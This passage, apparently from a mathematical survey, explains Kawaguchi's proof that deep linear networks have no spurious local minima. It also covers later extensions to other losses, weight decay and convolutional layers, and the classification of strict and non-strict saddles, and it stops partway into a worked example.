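### Why the 1989 proof does not carry over

At stationary points of low rank, Baldi and Hornik filled in the unused rows of W_1 without changing the output, then lowered the loss by moving W_2 towards its unique minimum. This second step fails in a deeper network. For example, the three-weight network with loss ½(abc − 1)² has a stationary point at the origin. After a is set to 0.1, changing only b or only c cannot lower the loss, because the other is still zero and the product abc stays zero.

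The usual derivative tests also become inconclusive. With one hidden layer, a point with zero gradient and no negative Hessian eigenvalues must be a global minimum. The origin of the three-weight network meets both conditions but is a saddle. Kawaguchi therefore uses the Hessian to rule out as many candidates as possible and analyzes the rest by perturbing the weights.

A small data set is enough to illustrate each part of the argument. Let the training inputs be (1, 0) and (0, 1), with targets (2, 0) and (0, 1). Then Σ_XX is the identity, the regression matrix R is diag(2, 1), and Σ = diag(4, 1). The loss is half the sum of the squared entries of W − diag(2, 1), where W is the end-to-end matrix. If N = 3 and every layer has two units, we can choose diagonal matrices W_k = diag(a_k, b_k), which gives

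L = ½(a_3a_2a_1 − 2)² + ½(b_3b_2b_1 − 1)².

When the matrices are diagonal, the network is two separate chains of three weights. Changing the off-diagonal entries connects the chains, and some of the descent directions below involve such changes.

### The gradient: Lemmas 4.1 and 4.2

Write A_k = W_N···W_{k+1} for the product of the matrices above layer k, and B_k = W_{k−1}···W_1 for the product of those below it. An empty product is the identity, so A_N = I and B_1 = I. Let

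G = Σ_i (Wx_i − y_i)x_iᵀ = WΣ_XX − Σ_YX.

G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the end-to-end matrix W. It is zero only when W = R, the linear map with the lowest loss, so any weight setting with G = 0 is a global minimum.

By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to W_k is A_kᵀGB_kᵀ. Lemma 4.1 states that the weights form a stationary point exactly when

A_kᵀGB_kᵀ = 0 for every k from 1 to N.

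Depth creates stationary points because A_k and B_k can make this product vanish even when G is not zero.

For k = 1 the equation is A_1ᵀG = 0. This has the same form as the equation that led to Baldi and Hornik's Fact 3, with A_1 in place of W_2, and the same algebra gives Lemma 4.2:

W = PR,

where P is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of A_1. The equation for k = N then gives PΣ = ΣP, as before, so P projects onto a set of eigenvectors of Σ. Since R has rank d_y, the rank of W equals the rank of A_1.

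The stationary points of a deep linear network therefore give the same functions, and so the same losses, as those of a network with one hidden layer of width p. In the example, W can be 0, diag(0, 1), diag(2, 0) or diag(2, 1), with losses of 2.5, 2, 0.5 and 0. Depth does change the number of ways to factor each of these matrices and the curvature at each factorisation.

### The Hessian: Lemmas 4.3 to 4.6

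Suppose every matrix W_k changes to W_k + D_k. The resulting change in W has a part F that is linear in the D_k, a part S that contains products of two of them, and higher-order terms. At a stationary point, the loss changes to second order by

½ Σ_i ‖Fx_i‖² + ⟨G, S⟩,

where ⟨G, S⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The sum of squares is never negative, so any negative curvature has to come from ⟨G, S⟩, which is zero unless at least two matrices change together. Lemma 4.3 contains this information in the form of blocks, one for each pair of matrices. The diagonal blocks come only from the sum of squares, while the blocks that pair W_1 with another matrix also contain the error.

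Lemma 4.4 derives a condition from those blocks. Let v be a vector that A_1 maps to zero. Adding v to a column of W_1 doesn't change the output, so the loss has no curvature in that direction. Suppose that changing another matrix W_k as well makes the two changes jointly contribute a nonzero amount m to ⟨G, S⟩. Multiplying the change in W_1 by t then changes that contribution to tm without affecting the sum of squares. When |t| is large, the total is negative for one sign of t and positive for the other, so the Hessian has eigenvalues of both signs.

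If the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, m must therefore be zero for every choice of v and every change to W_k. Let M_k = W_{k−1}···W_2 be the product of the matrices strictly between layer 1 and layer k. For each k from 2 to N, one of two conditions must hold:

- M_k maps to zero every vector that A_1 maps to zero, or
- A_kᵀG = 0.

The same is true if the Hessian has no positive eigenvalue. Corollary 4.5 restates the first condition as a requirement that the rank of W_N···W_k be at least that of M_k. The condition is most useful for k = N. Because A_N is the identity, either G = 0 and the point is a global minimum, or W_N preserves the rank of M_N.

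By Lemma 4.6, if the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue and G is not zero, then A_1 must use the eigenvectors of Σ with the largest eigenvalues. Kawaguchi derives this from the Hessian blocks for W_1 and W_N, which yield the inequality λ_j ≥ λ_k for every eigenvector u_j in use and every u_k not in use. If the inequality fails, tilting W_N as in the 1989 proof, while readjusting W_1 and leaving the matrices between them unchanged, lowers the loss.

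### Cases I and II: the middle matrices have rank p

The proof of part (ii) shows that any local minimum, which must satisfy all of these conditions, is global. It is divided into cases by the rank of M_N = W_{N−1}···W_2, the product that appears in part (iv).

In Case I, M_N has rank p, and the number of outputs d_y is at most p, the width of the narrowest hidden layer. If d_y < p, the last matrix has rank at most d_y, which is less than the rank of M_N, so the condition for k = N implies G = 0. If d_y = p, either G = 0 or A_1 has rank d_y. In the latter case, the columns of A_1 span the output space, so A_1ᵀG = 0 again implies G = 0.

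For example, when W_1 = diag(2, 0), W_2 = I and W_3 = diag(1, 0), the end-to-end matrix is diag(2, 0), the loss is 0.5 and all the gradients are zero. The middle matrix has rank 2, but W_3 has rank 1, so the Hessian must have a negative eigenvalue. The corresponding direction is in the second chain, which has weights 0, 1 and 0. If its first and last weights change to s and t, the loss is ½(st − 1)², the same as for the two-weight network, which has a strict saddle at s = t = 0.

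In Case II, M_N again has rank p, but the number of outputs d_y is greater than p. The end-to-end matrix cannot reach rank d_y, so it cannot equal R, and G cannot be zero. The condition for k = N then gives A_1 rank p, and Lemma 4.6 requires it to use the p leading eigenvectors. The function is therefore R followed by a projection onto those eigenvectors, which is the global minimum Baldi and Hornik found.

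A network with one unit in each hidden layer illustrates the condition on the same data. If W_1 is the row (0, 1), W_2 = 1 and W_3 is the column (0, 1), then W = diag(0, 1) and the loss is 2. The network uses the eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 and leaves out the one with eigenvalue 4. Tilting W_3 towards the missing eigenvector by 0.1 and readjusting W_1 lowers the loss to about 1.985.

In both cases, the Hessian shows that any stationary point with rank(M_N) = p either is a global minimum or has a direction of negative curvature. Part (iv) follows from this.

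### Case III: raising the rank without changing the loss

The remaining stationary points, where M_N has rank below p, exist only in networks with two or more hidden layers. Such a point can satisfy every condition in Lemmas 4.4 to 4.6 without being a local minimum, so the proof cannot rely on the Hessian alone.

The largest possible rank of the end-to-end matrix is r_max = min(p, d_y), because d_y ≤ d_x. If A_1 has rank r_max even though M_N has rank below p, then r_max must be d_y. In that case, the columns of A_1 span the output space, so G = 0 and the point is a global minimum. The rest of the argument assumes that A_1 has rank r < r_max.

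If we move a supposed local minimum by a small enough amount without changing the loss, the new point is also a local minimum. This is because a local minimum with loss ℓ has a neighbourhood where the loss is never below ℓ, and any other point inside it with loss ℓ has a smaller neighbourhood of its own within the first. The new point must therefore satisfy the same lemmas. Kawaguchi uses such moves to raise the rank of the product W_k···W_1, one matrix at a time.

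The first move changes W_1. The matrix A_1 has d_1 columns, where d_1 is the width of the first hidden layer, and its rank r is less than d_1, so it maps some nonzero vectors to zero. We can add small multiples of these vectors to the columns of W_1 without changing the end-to-end matrix A_1W_1. The part of W_1 that affects the output already has rank r, and we can choose the other part so that W_1 has full rank, which is at least r_max.

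Take k between 2 and N − 1, and suppose that earlier moves have raised the rank of B_k = W_{k−1}···W_1 to at least r_max. Since B_k = M_kW_1, M_k also has rank at least r_max. This is greater than the rank of A_1, so A_1 maps some vector to zero that M_k does not. The other possibility in Lemma 4.4 must therefore hold, so A_kᵀG = 0.

This equation shows that W_k has free directions as well. By the algebra of Lemma 4.2, it implies that W is R followed by the projection onto the column space of A_k. W is also R followed by the projection onto the column space of A_1, and R has rank d_y, so the two projections are equal and A_k has rank r. Layer k has at least p units, which is more than r, so A_k maps some nonzero vectors to zero. Adding small multiples of these vectors to the columns of W_k does not change the end-to-end matrix. Because B_k has rank at least r_max, a suitable choice raises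 the rank of W_kB_k to r_max too. None of these changes affects A_1, which still has rank r.

After the move for k = N − 1, the middle product M_N has rank at least r_max. If r_max = p, one of the earlier cases applies, and the new point must be a global minimum. If r_max < p, the condition for k = N gives G = 0, so the new point must again be a global minimum. But the end-to-end matrix has rank r_max at every global minimum, and it still has rank r at the new point. This contradiction shows that the original point was not a local minimum.

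The diagonal network makes the moves visible. Start from

W_1 = diag(2, 0), W_2 = diag(1, 0), W_3 = diag(1, 0).

The end-to-end matrix is diag(2, 0) and the loss is 0.5, as in the example for Case I, but the middle matrix now has rank 1. All three weights in the second chain are zero.

| Move | Second chain (b_1, b_2, b_3) | Rank of W_2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Change W_1 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
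| Change W_2 | (0.1, 0.1, 0) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Change W_3 | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 2 | 0.499 |

After the change to W_2, the point belongs to Case I. It is no longer stationary, because the derivative of the loss with respect to b_3 is −0.01. A small increase in b_3 therefore lowers the loss. We could have used 0.001 or any smaller positive number instead of 0.1, so there are points with lower loss arbitrarily close to the starting point.

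With N matrices, the argument can require N − 1 preparatory moves, compared with one in Baldi and Hornik's proof. The resulting decrease in loss may be tiny. In a chain of five weights with loss ½(b_5b_4b_3b_2b_1 − 1)², moving every weight from 0 to 0.1 lowers the loss from 0.5 to only about 0.49999. The proof only has to show that lower points exist near the saddle, and it gives no useful bound on how far training must move to reach a substantially lower loss.

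### Why there are no local maxima

Part (ii) rules out spurious local minima, but a stationary point could still be a local maximum. For part (iii), Kawaguchi first supposes that A_1 is not zero. As in the 1989 proof, arbitrarily small changes to W_1 alone can then raise the loss, so the point is not a local maximum.

If A_1 is zero, a second induction, similar to the one in Case III, shows that if the point were a local maximum, small changes could make A_1 nonzero without changing the loss. Another small change would then raise the loss. In the three-weight network, for example, moving from the origin to (0, 0.1, 0.1) leaves the loss the same, and making the first weight slightly negative then raises it.

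Convexity in each matrix also gives a shorter proof that the loss has no local maximum. A convex function can have a local maximum only if it is constant nearby. At a local maximum of the loss, a small change to any one matrix would therefore leave the loss the same and lead to another local maximum. Changing the matrices one after another would reach every point in a small region, so the loss would be constant there. Because the loss is a polynomial in the weights, it would then be constant everywhere, which it is not.

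The lemmas also prove part (i). If the first and last matrices are zero and the middle product M_N is any nonzero matrix, the point is stationary and G = −Σ_YX is nonzero, but W_N has lower rank than M_N. By Corollary 4.5, the Hessian then has both positive and negative eigenvalues. The loss is therefore neither convex nor concave, because a convex function's Hessian has no negative eigenvalues and a concave function's has no positive ones.

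### Where non-strict saddles can occur

Part (iv) restricts non-strict saddles to points where W_{N−1}···W_2 has rank below p. The starting point in the table is one of them. Let s be the linear part of the change in the upper-left entry of W, x the change in the lower-left entry of W_3 and y the change in the upper-right entry of W_1. To second order, the loss changes by

½[s² + 3x² + (x − y)²].

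This is never negative, so no direction has negative curvature, although the table shows a way down through the third-order term b_3b_2b_1.

But low rank does not guarantee that a saddle is non-strict. Replacing W_3 = diag(1, 0) with the identity, while keeping the other two matrices, leaves the function at diag(2, 0), the loss at 0.5, the rank of the middle matrix at 1 and all the gradients at zero. The second chain now has weights (0, 0, 1), and changing its first two weights to s and t gives a loss of ½(st − 1)², so the saddle is strict. Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz later worked out exactly which saddles are strict.

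The same distinction affects a detail in the proof of Corollary 2.4. To show that non-strict saddles exist, Kawaguchi sets every matrix except the last to zero, lets the last be arbitrary, and states that the whole Hessian is zero. This is correct with four or more matrices, because a second-order term changes only two of them and leaves at least one zero matrix in every product. With three matrices, the Hessian is zero only if W_3 is also zero. In the three-weight network, for example, the points where only the last weight is nonzero are strict saddles. The corollary still holds because the all-zero point is a non-strict saddle.

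In networks with one hidden layer, the negative curvature at a saddle already appears as training approaches it. Kawaguchi therefore suggested that these networks can be trained in polynomial time, by a method that uses second derivatives or by a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. For deeper networks, Kawaguchi left open how to deal efficiently with non-strict saddles.

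## Which assumptions do the linear results need?

Kawaguchi's theorem assumes the squared loss and certain conditions on the training data, but allows hidden layers of any width. Later proofs rule out spurious local minima without the data conditions. Whether the squared loss is also unnecessary depends on whether any hidden layer is narrow, meaning that it has fewer units than both the input and the output. If no layer is narrow, the result holds for any convex differentiable loss, but with a narrow layer it depends on special properties of the squared loss.

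These results also assume that every weight can vary freely and that the loss depends only on the end-to-end matrix. Convolutional layers violate the first assumption and weight decay violates the second, and either can create spurious local minima.

### The conditions on the data

Lu and Kawaguchi dropped Kawaguchi's requirements that d_y ≤ d_x and that Σ has distinct eigenvalues. They needed only that X and Y, the matrices whose columns are the training inputs and targets, have full row rank, meaning that no input coordinate is a linear combination of the other input coordinates, and likewise for the targets. *Depth creates no more spurious local minima* (2019) then removed the remaining conditions, in what it describes as the first unconditional proof for the squared loss.

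Without the data conditions, the optimal function may not be unique. For example, if an autoencoder has one hidden unit and training inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), both eigenvalues of Σ are 1. Projecting onto any line through the origin then gives a squared error of 1, so infinitely many functions are optimal. If the inputs do not span the input space, how the network maps the missing directions does not affect the loss. Neither case creates a spurious local minimum.

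### A shorter proof

Lu and Kawaguchi compare two problems. The deep problem is to choose W_1, …, W_N to minimise the squared loss. The shallow problem is to choose a single matrix R of rank at most r_max to minimise the same loss. They show that every local minimum of the deep problem has the same loss as some local minimum of the shallow one, and that the shallow problem has no spurious local minima.

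The first step is difficult because a small change to a product may require a large change to its factors. Take a network with one input, one hidden unit and two outputs, where W_1 = 0 and W_2 is the column (1, 0). The end-to-end matrix is (0, 0). To change it to (0, ε), we need a nonzero W_1, but then the first entry of W_2 has to fall from 1 to 0. However small ε is, no nearby weights produce (0, ε). Baldi's argument for merging layers did not address this possibility.

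The problem does not arise when the product has rank r_max. Every nearby matrix of rank at most r_max is then a product of nearby factors, so a local minimum in the weights is also a local minimum among the matrices. The proof therefore moves a low-rank local minimum to one of rank r_max without changing the loss. With the other matrices fixed, choosing W_k is a least-squares problem, and one of its solutions has full rank. A small step towards that solution gives W_k full rank and leaves the loss the same. Similar steps, taken outwards from the narrowest layer, raise the rank of the whole product to r_max. As in Kawaguchi's Case III, each new point is still a local minimum if the steps are small enough.

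The second step applies a version of Baldi and Hornik's tilt to R itself. The proof doesn't need the Hessian of the deep network.

### Wide networks with other losses

Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, proved that if no hidden layer is narrow, every local minimum is global for any convex differentiable loss, with no conditions on the data. The theorem covers the logistic and cross-entropy losses, which are standard in classification, if every hidden layer has at least as many units as there are classes.

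Let f(W) be the loss as a function of the end-to-end matrix, and let G be its gradient. Laurent and von Brecht show that G = 0 at every local minimum in the weights, even if f is not convex. If f is convex, any point where G = 0 is a global minimum.

The small network with W_1 = 0 and W_2 = (1, 0) illustrates the proof. The derivative with respect to W_1 is W_2ᵀG = G_1, the first entry of G, so G_1 = 0 at a stationary point. Because W_1 = 0, we can change W_2 to (1, δ) without changing the output. If the original point is a local minimum, the new point is also one for small nonzero δ, so G_1 + δG_2 = 0. Since G_1 = 0, G_2 must also be zero.

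For a deeper network, suppose that the input is no wider than the output; the other case follows by transposing all the matrices. If W_{N−1}···W_1 maps no nonzero vector to zero, the stationarity equation for W_N gives G = 0. Otherwise, let k be the first layer for which W_k···W_1 maps a nonzero vector to zero. Layer k is at least as wide as the input, so some direction in it receives no signal from any input, and the same is true of every hidden layer above it. We can change how W_{k+1}, …, W_N act on these unused directions without changing the network's function. If the changes are small, every resulting point is also a local minimum, so the stationarity equations hold there too. Subtracting these equations from one another removes the matrices above layer k one at a time, until only G = 0 remains.

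The loss has to be differentiable. In the same network, let x and y be the two entries of the end-to-end matrix, and let

f(x, y) = |x| + max(1 − y, 0).

This function is convex, and its minimum value is 0, at x = 0 and y ≥ 1. At the weights W_1 = 0 and W_2 = (1, 0), its value is 1. Raising y alone would lower it, but all nearby weights that change the output make |y| much smaller than |x|. The increase from |x| therefore outweighs the decrease from y, and these weights are a spurious local minimum. Convexity matters too. The function f(x, y) = x² − y² has a saddle at the origin, but the same weights are a local minimum, again because |y| < |x| whenever nearby weights change the output.

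### A test for global minima

The theorems so far give no way to tell a global minimum from a saddle. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2017), in *Global optimality conditions for deep neural networks*, provided a test for the squared loss, under full-rank and distinct-eigenvalue conditions much like Kawaguchi's:

- If no hidden layer is narrow, a stationary point is a global minimum exactly when the end-to-end matrix has rank r_max.
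- If some hidden layer is narrow, the end-to-end matrix must have rank r_max, and the product of the matrices above the narrowest layer must have the r_max leading eigenvectors of Σ as a basis for its column space.

Every other stationary point is a saddle. Yun and colleagues also proved this for networks with more outputs than inputs, which Kawaguchi's theorem does not cover.

When no layer is narrow and d_y ≤ d_x, an end-to-end matrix of rank d_y means that A_1, the product of the matrices above the first layer, also has rank d_y. G is then zero by the argument in Kawaguchi's Case I.

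In the earlier example with R = diag(2, 1) and two units per layer, only diag(2, 1) is optimal, because it is the only one of the four possible end-to-end matrices with rank 2. With one hidden unit, diag(0, 1) and diag(2, 0) both have the maximum rank of 1, so we need the column space to identify diag(2, 0) as the optimum.

The test takes little computation, whereas no efficient test exists for non-convex problems in general. But it applies only at exact stationary points, which training usually just approaches. For example, when all three matrices are close to their values at the saddle diag(2, 0), the network can compute diag(2, 0.001). This matrix has rank 2 and the derivatives are only about 0.01 in size, but the loss is 0.499. A safer check uses a bound from the proof, which shows that the norm of the gradient for W_1 is at least the smallest singular value of A_1 times the norm of G.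 So a small gradient is evidence of a near-optimal fit only if that singular value is not also small.

Yun and colleagues also recover a result of Moritz Hardt and Tengyu Ma on residual networks, whose layers compute (I + W_k)x. In the region where every W_k shortens all nonzero vectors, no layer can map a nonzero vector to zero. The end-to-end matrix therefore has full rank, and every stationary point in the region is a global minimum. Hardt and Ma required the true linear map to have a positive determinant. Yun and colleagues drop this condition, but doing so adds little. The network's determinant is always positive in the region, so if the true map's determinant is negative, the region contains no stationary points.

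### Reachable matrices and their factorisations

Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, explain these results by separating the set of reachable matrices from the way the weights parametrise it. A stationary point is pure if its end-to-end matrix is also a stationary point of the loss on the reachable set. Otherwise it is spurious, meaning that it exists only because of the parametrisation. This use of "spurious" differs from the one in "spurious local minimum".

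In the two-weight network, the reachable set contains every real number p = ab. The loss ½(p − 1)² is stationary only at p = 1, so the global minima, where ab = 1, are pure. The saddle at a = b = 0 comes from the parametrisation, since the loss has slope −1 with respect to p at p = 0. If a stationary point is pure, every other factorisation of the same matrix is also stationary. This can fail for stationary points that come from the parametrisation. For example, the weights (a, b) = (0.1, 0) also give p = 0, but increasing b slightly lowers the loss.

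Suppose that the loss is smooth, the end-to-end matrix at a stationary point has rank below r_max, and G is not zero. Then other weights arbitrarily close to that point compute the same matrix but are not stationary, so, as in Case III, the point cannot be a local minimum. Any spurious local minimum of a smooth convex loss must therefore have rank r_max and be pure, which means that its end-to-end matrix is already a local minimum of the loss over the reachable set.

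If no hidden layer is narrow, the reachable set contains all matrices of the right size, and a convex loss on this set has no spurious local minima. This gives Laurent and von Brecht's theorem for smooth losses. With a narrow layer, the reachable set is not convex. For example, if the narrowest layer has width 1, the set contains diag(2, 0) and diag(0, 2), which have rank 1, but not their midpoint, the identity, which has rank 2.

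A stronger result holds for linear networks with one output. For any smooth convex loss, every stationary point either computes the zero map or is a global minimum.

### Why the squared loss is special when a layer is narrow

Laurent and von Brecht noted that their argument fails when the network has a narrow layer, because G may be nonzero at every reachable matrix. Trager and colleagues pointed out that a narrow layer alone does not produce spurious local minima, since the squared loss has none even then.

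A slight change to the squared loss can create them. Take the earlier data with R = diag(2, 1), and one hidden unit. Suppose that errors count c times as much when the target is 0:

L = ½[(w_11 − 2)² + (w_22 − 1)² + c(w_12² + w_21²)].

For any c > 0, this loss is smooth and convex in the end-to-end matrix. The losses of diag(2, 0) and diag(0, 1) are still 0.5 and 2. Tilting the second matrix towards the first, while keeping the rank at 1, gives w_12 = w_21 = s, w_11 = s² and w_22 = 1. The loss is then

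2 + (c − 2)s² + ½s⁴.

With the ordinary squared loss, c = 1, so the loss falls and diag(0, 1) is a saddle. If c = 3, every other rank-one matrix close to diag(0, 1) has a higher loss, so weights that compute diag(0, 1) are a spurious local minimum. Adding depth does not remove this minimum as long as some layer has only one unit. With two units in every hidden layer, the network can fit the first target separately, and the local minimum disappears.

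For a target matrix diag(σ_1, σ_2) with σ_1 > σ_2, the same calculation gives a spurious local minimum when c > σ_1/σ_2. So for any c > 1, some data produce a spurious local minimum.

The ordinary squared loss is special because it measures Euclidean distance, which weights all entries equally and does not change under rotation. This still works when the inputs are correlated, because multiplying W by the square root of Σ_XX preserves rank and turns the loss into an ordinary squared distance plus a constant. Trager and colleagues compare this to the squared distance from a fixed point to the points on a circle. That distance generally has two stationary points, wherever the fixed point is, but on an ellipse it can have two or four.

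Trager and colleagues experimented with 3 × 3 matrices of rank at most one. For almost every target, the squared loss has three stationary points on this set, only one of which is a local minimum. In each of 2,000 trials, they applied a random linear change of coordinates to the loss and drew a random target. In 1,403 of the trials there was more than one local minimum, and in 33 there were four.

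| | Squared loss | Other smooth convex losses |
|---|---|---|
| No narrow hidden layer | Every local minimum is global | Every local minimum is global |
| A narrow hidden layer | Every local minimum is global | Spurious local minima can exist |

### Weight decay

Weight decay, the penalty on squared weights that Kunin and colleagues added to linear autoencoders, makes the loss depend on the separate matrices as well as their product. In *The loss surface of deep linear networks* (2018), Mehta, Chen and colleagues computed all the stationary points of small networks with such a penalty and found local minima that were not global.

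The three-weight network shows where they come from. With weight decay of strength λ, its loss is

½(abc − 1)² + ½λ(a² + b² + c²).

Near zero, the data term changes only at third order, but the penalty grows at second order. The Hessian at the origin is λ times the identity, so even very weak weight decay turns the saddle into a local minimum. At any other stationary point, all the weights have the same size t, which satisfies t⁴ − t + λ = 0. This equation has two positive solutions when λ is small. The larger solution gives a local minimum, and the smaller gives a strict saddle between that minimum and the origin.

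| Strength λ | All-zero point | Nonzero local minima |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Non-strict saddle | Global |
| Between 0 and about 0.397 | Spurious local minimum | Global |
| Between about 0.397 and 0.472 | Global minimum | Spurious |
| Above about 0.472 | Global minimum | None |

At λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.5 at the origin and about 0.145 at the nonzero minima. With only two weights, the Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues λ + 1 and λ − 1, so the origin is a strict saddle for λ < 1 and the global minimum for λ ≥ 1.

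In *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022) proved that this difference holds for networks of any width with one output. The all-zero point is a saddle or the global minimum with one hidden layer, but always a local minimum with two or more. They argue that standard starting weights can be close enough to zero for training to converge to it in a deep network, particularly when the inputs and targets are weakly correlated. They also found that strong weight decay reduced the performance of ResNet18, a nonlinear image classifier, to that of a trivial model. This does not show that training got stuck in a spurious minimum, since strong weight decay can also make the all-zero point globally optimal.

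Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, classified all the stationary points for any number of outputs. They approximate a matrix Y by W_N···W_1 with weight decay on each factor, which corresponds to training a linear network on orthogonal inputs. Earlier work had shown that for N = 2, every stationary point is a global minimum or a strict saddle. For N ≥ 3, a stationary point is a local minimum if it uses the leading singular directions of Y and each nonzero singular value is the larger of two possible solutions, as in the three-weight network. If weight decay is weak, there is a local minimum for every rank from zero up to the highest useful rank, and only the one with the highest rank is global.

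Non-strict saddles occur only when the two positive solutions coincide, which requires the product of the penalty strengths to equal an exact value. Weight decay therefore almost always removes the non-strict saddles of a deep linear network, but it can leave spurious local minima in their place. Chen and colleagues conclude that gradient descent from random starting weights will almost always reach a local minimum, though not necessarily a global one. *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) gives convergence guarantees for gradient descent with weight decay. Any guarantee of reaching a nonzero global minimum must depend on the starting weights, because weights that start close enough to zero converge to zero.

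### Convolutional layers

In a convolutional layer, every unit applies the same short list of weights, called a filter, to a different stretch of the input. The layer's matrix therefore has repeated entries and fixed zeros. Kohn, Merkh and colleagues (2021) showed in *Geometry of Linear Convolutional Networks* that linear networks of this kind can have spurious local minima even with the squared loss. They described the question of whether networks with missing connections can have such minima as apparently still open, and traced it to a 1989 paper.

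Their simplest example has three inputs, two hidden units and one output, with filters (a, b) and (c, d). The end-to-end matrix is

(A, B, C) = (ac, ad + bc, bd).

These are the coefficients of (ax + b)(cx + d), a quadratic that factors into real linear terms. The network can therefore represent only matrices with B² ≥ 4AC, whereas a fully connected network with the same widths can represent matrices with any values of A, B and C.

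Suppose the three inputs are the unit vectors and the targets are 3, 0 and 2. The polynomial 3x² + 2 has no real roots, so the network cannot fit the targets exactly. With a = c = 0 and bd = 2, it computes (0, 0, 2) and has loss 4.5. With b = d = 0 and ac = 3, it computes (3, 0, 0) and has loss 2. The first point is a spurious local minimum. Making A slightly positive reduces the first error, but it also forces B² to be at least 4AC, which increases the loss by more than the smaller first error reduces it. In a fully connected network, the same point is not stationary, because changing the weight from the first input to the second hidden unit lowers the loss.

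At both points, the two layers have the same filter up to scale. Kohn and colleagues predict that training will often lead to such repeated filters. They show that when the filter moves one position at a time, every stationary point is either a global minimum or corresponds to a polynomial with a repeated root. Filter sizes also affect whether the network can represent every end-to-end filter of the right length. It can if at most one filter has an even number of weights. For example, filters of lengths 3 and 2 can produce any cubic, because every real cubic has a real linear factor.

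The stride, the number of positions a filter moves at each step, also matters. *Function Space and Critical Points of Linear Convolutional Networks* (2023) proves that with generic data, the squared loss and all strides greater than one, no nonzero stationary point comes only from the parametrisation. This is false for fully connected linear networks and for convolutional ones with stride one.

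## Which saddle points of deep linear networks have no downward curvature?

Kawaguchi's theorem implies that every non-strict saddle of a deep linear network is a point where the product of the middle matrices has low rank, but some saddles with this property are strict. Achour and colleagues made the same assumptions as Kawaguchi and found a condition that exactly separates strict from non-strict saddles. It uses only the ranks of certain products of weight matrices, so checking it doesn't require computing the Hessian.

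### The classification

At a stationary point, the end-to-end matrix W is the regression matrix R followed by projection onto the span of some of the eigenvectors of Σ. All the eigenvectors of Σ are numbered from the largest eigenvalue down. Let S be the set of indices of the eigenvectors used in the projection. The size of S is the rank r of W.

The set S is leading if it consists of 1, …, r, so that the network uses the r eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The empty set, for r = 0, counts as leading. Theorem 7 of Achour and colleagues then sorts all the stationary points, using a property called "tightened" that the next part defines:

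| Rank r | Set S | Tightened | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| r_max | Leading | Yes or no | Global minimum |
| At most r_max | Not leading | Yes or no | Strict saddle |
| Below r_max | Leading | No | Strict saddle |
| Below r_max | Leading | Yes | Non-strict saddle |

If S is not leading, the network uses an eigenvector with a smaller eigenvalue than one it leaves out. Tilting the first eigenvector toward the second, as Baldi and Hornik did, then lowers the loss at second order. Achour and colleagues adapt this tilt to any depth.

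If S is leading and r is below r_max, W is the best matrix of its rank, so the loss can fall only if the rank rises. Such a point is always a saddle. It is strict if changing two of the weight matrices is enough to raise the rank, and non-strict if three or more have to change together.

### Pivots, complementary blocks and tightened points

We write the weight matrices in the order W_N, …, W_1, followed by Σ_XY. Σ_XY has one column for each output and W_N has one row for each output, so W_N can follow Σ_XY and the sequence forms a cycle. We can multiply any run of consecutive matrices on this cycle.

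A pivot is a pair of layers (i, j) with i > j. Taking W_i and W_j out of the cycle leaves two runs of matrices, whose products are the complementary blocks of the pivot:

- The inner block is W_{i−1}···W_{j+1}, the product of the matrices between the two layers.
- The outer block is W_{j−1}···W_1Σ_XYW_N···W_{i+1}, which goes the other way round the cycle, through Σ_XY.

If the two layers are adjacent, the inner block is the identity because no layers lie between them. For the pivot (N, 1), the outer block is just Σ_XY.

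At a stationary point, both blocks have rank at least r. The inner block is a factor of W, which has rank r. The outer block is a factor of WΣ_XYW, which equals ΣW at a stationary point and has rank r because Σ is invertible.

A pivot is tightened if at least one of its two blocks has rank exactly r. A stationary point is tightened if all N(N−1)/2 of its pivots are tightened.

The pivots matter because negative curvature at a stationary point can come only from changing two matrices together. If both blocks of a pivot have rank above r, they can carry more than the eigenvectors already in use, and small changes to W_i and W_j can use this extra rank to create a new path from input to output. If one block has rank r, changing W_i and W_j cannot complete the path because it is also broken elsewhere.

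### One hidden layer, and three matrices of rank r

A network with one hidden layer has only the pivot (2, 1). The pivot's inner block is the identity, whose rank is the width of the hidden layer, and its outer block is Σ_XY, whose rank is the number of outputs. Both ranks are at least r_max, so no stationary point with r < r_max is tightened. Every saddle is therefore strict, as Kawaguchi had already stated in Corollary 2.4.

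In deeper networks, a stationary point is tightened whenever at least three of the weight matrices have rank r. A pivot removes two matrices from the cycle, so at least one of the three remains in the inner or the outer block. That block has rank at most r, and no block has rank below r, so its rank is exactly r. The all-zero point is the simplest example, because W and all the weight matrices have rank zero there.

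The three-weight network shows why the number is three. The product of its weights becomes nonzero only when every zero weight changes. Two weights are zero at its strict saddles, and all three are zero at its non-strict saddle.

Three matrices of rank r are sufficient but not always necessary. Suppose that a network has two inputs, two hidden layers of one unit each, and one output. The training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with targets 1 and 0, so only the first input helps to predict the target. Let W_1 = (0, 1) and W_2 = W_3 = 0. Then r = 0, but W_1 has rank 1, and only two of the matrices have rank r. The point is nevertheless tightened, because the outer block for the pivot (3, 2) is W_1Σ_XY, which is zero: the hidden unit reads only the useless input. To check this directly, change the weights to W_1 = (a, 1 + b), W_2 = c and W_3 = d. The loss becomes

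½(acd − 1)² + ½c²d²(1 + b)².

Its first term after the constant ½ is −acd, which is third-order, so the saddle is non-strict. If W_1 were (1, 0) instead, changing only c and d would give a loss of ½(cd − 1)², and the saddle would be strict.

Kawaguchi's part (iv) uses only the product of the matrices between the first and the last, which is the inner block for the pivot (N, 1). Achour and colleagues report that Yacine Chitour, Zhenyu Liao and Romain Couillet had found a related condition for strictness, under further assumptions, which requires this product to have rank above r. Both conditions are special cases of the new theorem, and they can miss strict saddles where the spare capacity belongs to a different pivot.

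### Two saddles with the same function

The network that illustrated Kawaguchi's proof, with Σ_XX equal to the identity and Σ_YX = diag(2, 1), is small enough to check every pivot. Take again

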